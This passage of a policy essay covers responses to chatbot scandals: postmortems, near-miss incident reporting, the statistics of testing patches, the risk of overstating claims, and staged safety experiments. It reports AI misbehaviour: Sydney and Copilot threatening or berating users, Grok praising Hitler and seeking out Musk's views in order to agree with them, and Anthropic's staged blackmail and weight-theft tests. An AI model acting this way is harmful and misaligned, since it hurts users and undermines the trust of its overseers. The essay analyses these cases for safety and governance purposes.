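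Some writers on preparing for such incidents think that news coverage in the first 48 to 72 hours largely determines whether people see an incident as one bad product or a general problem. That range looks too precise, but speed matters. Microsoft blamed long chats the day after Roose's conversation with Sydney.

A hurried response can also make things worse. One MIRI researcher guessed that a warning shot in 2023 would have had an 85 percent chance of making no major difference, a 12 percent chance of making the situation a lot worse and a 3 percent chance of making it a lot better. He had in mind an event at least a tenth as deadly as the attacks of September 11, and he stressed that his numbers were unreliable. But one of his reasons also applies to smaller events. Frightened people can quickly adopt bad rules that are hard to remove later, which is a good reason to write proposals before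 the next scandal.

### Postmortems that name the cause

Investigators examine every airplane crash in detail, and the supplement to If Anyone Builds It credits what they learn with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. A commenter on Elmore's argument thought accidents are mainly useful because they give engineers a real failure to reproduce and study, which matters even when nobody's political views change.

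OpenAI showed that a company can improve on a poor first explanation. Willison (2025) called its first post about GPT-4o "relatively thin" and was delighted by the detailed one that followed. OpenAI's account seems to have helped others, since xAI cited it when adding its own test for sycophancy.

A useful postmortem would explain what the developer changed, whether undoing the change stops the behavior, and why the company's tests missed it. It should also say what the developer still cannot explain. That would help alignment research the most, because it is a direct reason for more study. For example, xAI could have written that it knew which three instructions triggered Grok's behavior but not why they led it to praise Hitler.

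Companies have little reason to publish a candid postmortem of a chatbot scandal. It could help someone who is suing them, and it may make them look worse than a competitor that stays silent. A law could remove the second problem by requiring every large developer to publish a postmortem after a serious public failure. The company's lawyers would edit it heavily, so an outside investigator would need access to the model and the company's records to check it.

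### Reporting failures that hurt nobody

Most rules on reporting AI incidents would miss a minor chatbot scandal, because they apply only when somebody has suffered harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions in laws and public databases, and finds no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely have one. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the type, but its definition doesn't include near misses. The public AI Incident Database does accept them.

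Those industries define incidents by what happened, whether or not anyone was hurt. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives examples from American rules. Nuclear operators must report an event that could have disabled the backup system for removing heat, even if they never needed the system. Laboratories must report any escape of an organism from containment, such as a spill, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

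A similar rule for chatbots might require a report whenever a developer withdraws a model or changes its instructions to stop unintended behavior. Sydney, GPT-4o and Grok would all have qualified. Thousands of trivial faults would also qualify, so the rule would need a threshold, perhaps threats against users or a breach of the developer's published safety rules. The second threshold would give developers an incentive to make fewer safety promises, a drawback that *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* acknowledges in its own proposal.

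*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) advises policymakers to develop tools that flag "viral but low-severity cases", because media attention makes them look more common or important than they are. Sydney was such a case, so the advice is also an objection to using chatbot scandals like it as evidence. The advice makes sense for an agency deciding where people are suffering most. But a harmless incident can still reveal a serious fault, so a reporting system should record the harm and the suspected cause separately.

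Developers can't supply all the reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They also list as an open question whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or several. For judging patches, it is best to give each recurrence its own entry and link it to the earlier ones. Otherwise, a database might record that Grok called itself MechaHitler twice without showing that the second time came after a fix.

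### Checking whether a patch held

To check a company's claim that it has fixed a chatbot, outsiders need a test that the chatbot could fail. If the behavior is rare, the test has to be large. If the true rate of threats is p, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A thousand clean conversations therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000. If the chatbot originally made threats in one conversation in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 clean conversations to show that the rate had fallen at all, and about 300,000 to show that it had fallen tenfold.

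Automated testing makes these numbers feasible, but the test conversations must also resemble those that bring out the behavior. Repeating the posts that provoked Grok on July 8 would not have revealed the faults that xAI acknowledged a week later. One fault, which Willison (2025) recorded, was that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk so that it could agree with them. Testers should therefore vary the original prompts and repeat the tests on later versions of the model.

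Results also need a form that people notice. Experiments by Rachit Dubey suggest that people soon get used to gradual change, and that they see more urgency in a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze each winter, than in a temperature curve. A tester could report whether a behavior returned after the fix. Reporting only that would be unfair to a company that had reduced the behavior from one conversation in a hundred to one in a million, so the tester should publish the rate too.

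Sometimes the tests will show that a patch worked. Advocates should then say so, even though it weakens their case, because few people will trust their complaints about failed patches if they ignore the successful ones.

### The risk of crying wolf

Kevin Roose, whose article made Sydney famous, later said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing new systems and the world hadn't ended. A writer sympathetic to AI safety looked for failed predictions that would support this complaint, partly by asking on Twitter, and found almost none. The search was informal, and most of the people who saw the Twitter request probably shared the writer's views.

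The writer did find calls for strict rules that now look premature. One nonprofit had classed models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations as a possible existential risk, a level that publicly released models had already passed. Asking for precautions is different from predicting a disaster, but someone who remembers only the alarm may confuse the two. Precautions that work can also look foolish later. Programmers spent years fixing the date problem that threatened computers in 2000, and many people now remember it as a false alarm.

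Overstating what a chatbot scandal shows is especially risky because the facts can come out within days. Anyone who claimed in May 2025 that Grok had developed racist politics of its own would soon have had to explain why deleting one instruction stopped the behavior. The company could then have used the mistake to dismiss more careful critics.

Advocates can make a claim that is both forceful and easy to defend. After most of these scandals, they could truthfully have said that the company did not foresee the behavior and could not fully explain it. The best argument against caution is that hedged language rarely moves people to act. A commenter on the search for failed predictions argued that urgent political action needs confident public statements, and that only technical people would hold overconfidence against the speaker. But journalists ask technical people to explain chatbot failures,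 so their opinion reaches the public too.

### Staged failures

Researchers can produce a warning without waiting for a scandal, as Anthropic did with its blackmail tests. The usual complaint is that the researchers arranged the result. One critic compared such reports to giving a man drugs that make him aggressive, then calling him dangerous because he attacked someone. The critic was objecting to a campaign account's post that described Anthropic's experiment on deception as Claude trying to steal its own weights. One of the researchers also felt that the post implied a real escape attempt, while another reader thought it quoted the researcher almost word for word. Even an accurate summary can mislead people if it leaves out the experimental setup.

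Engineers often stage failures. People don't accuse a crash-test laboratory of manipulation when it drives a car into a wall, because they know the crash is deliberate and the laboratory can repeat it. AI researchers who stage failures can earn similar trust by stating the setup in the first sentence of an announcement, publishing their prompts and unsuccessful attempts, and inviting skeptics to run the test themselves.

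A scandal and a staged test can also support each other. If researchers reproduced a public failure soon after it happened and then varied the conditions, nobody could say they had invented the behavior, and skeptics could repeat the test. This would require access to the model before the company replaced it.

### Is it wrong to hope for a scandal?

Elmore finds it callous to hope for disasters that would make her own work easier, and says she will never do it. The supplement from If Anyone Builds It objects on practical grounds, advising against doing nothing while "praying for a minor catastrophe". Both are mainly concerned with events that might kill people. But chatbot scandals raise a milder version of the problem, because some people who receive messages like Sydney's may not find them funny. Copilot sent cruel messages to a user who said they had post-traumatic stress disorder.

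One commenter answered that people could hope for windows of opportunity that don't require anyone to suffer, since an election, a film or an impressive new product can also make officials pay attention. A stronger answer is that people can want a fault to come to light early without wanting it to exist. If a company has already built a chatbot that threatens people, it is better for this to emerge in a conversation with a journalist than in one with someone who is suicidal.

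That answer applies only to existing faults. It doesn't justify creating one, or keeping quiet about one in the hope that a public failure will be more persuasive. People who write about preparing for warning shots say explicitly that nobody should try to cause one. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw before launch should report it to the developer, even if this prevents a scandal that would have helped the field.
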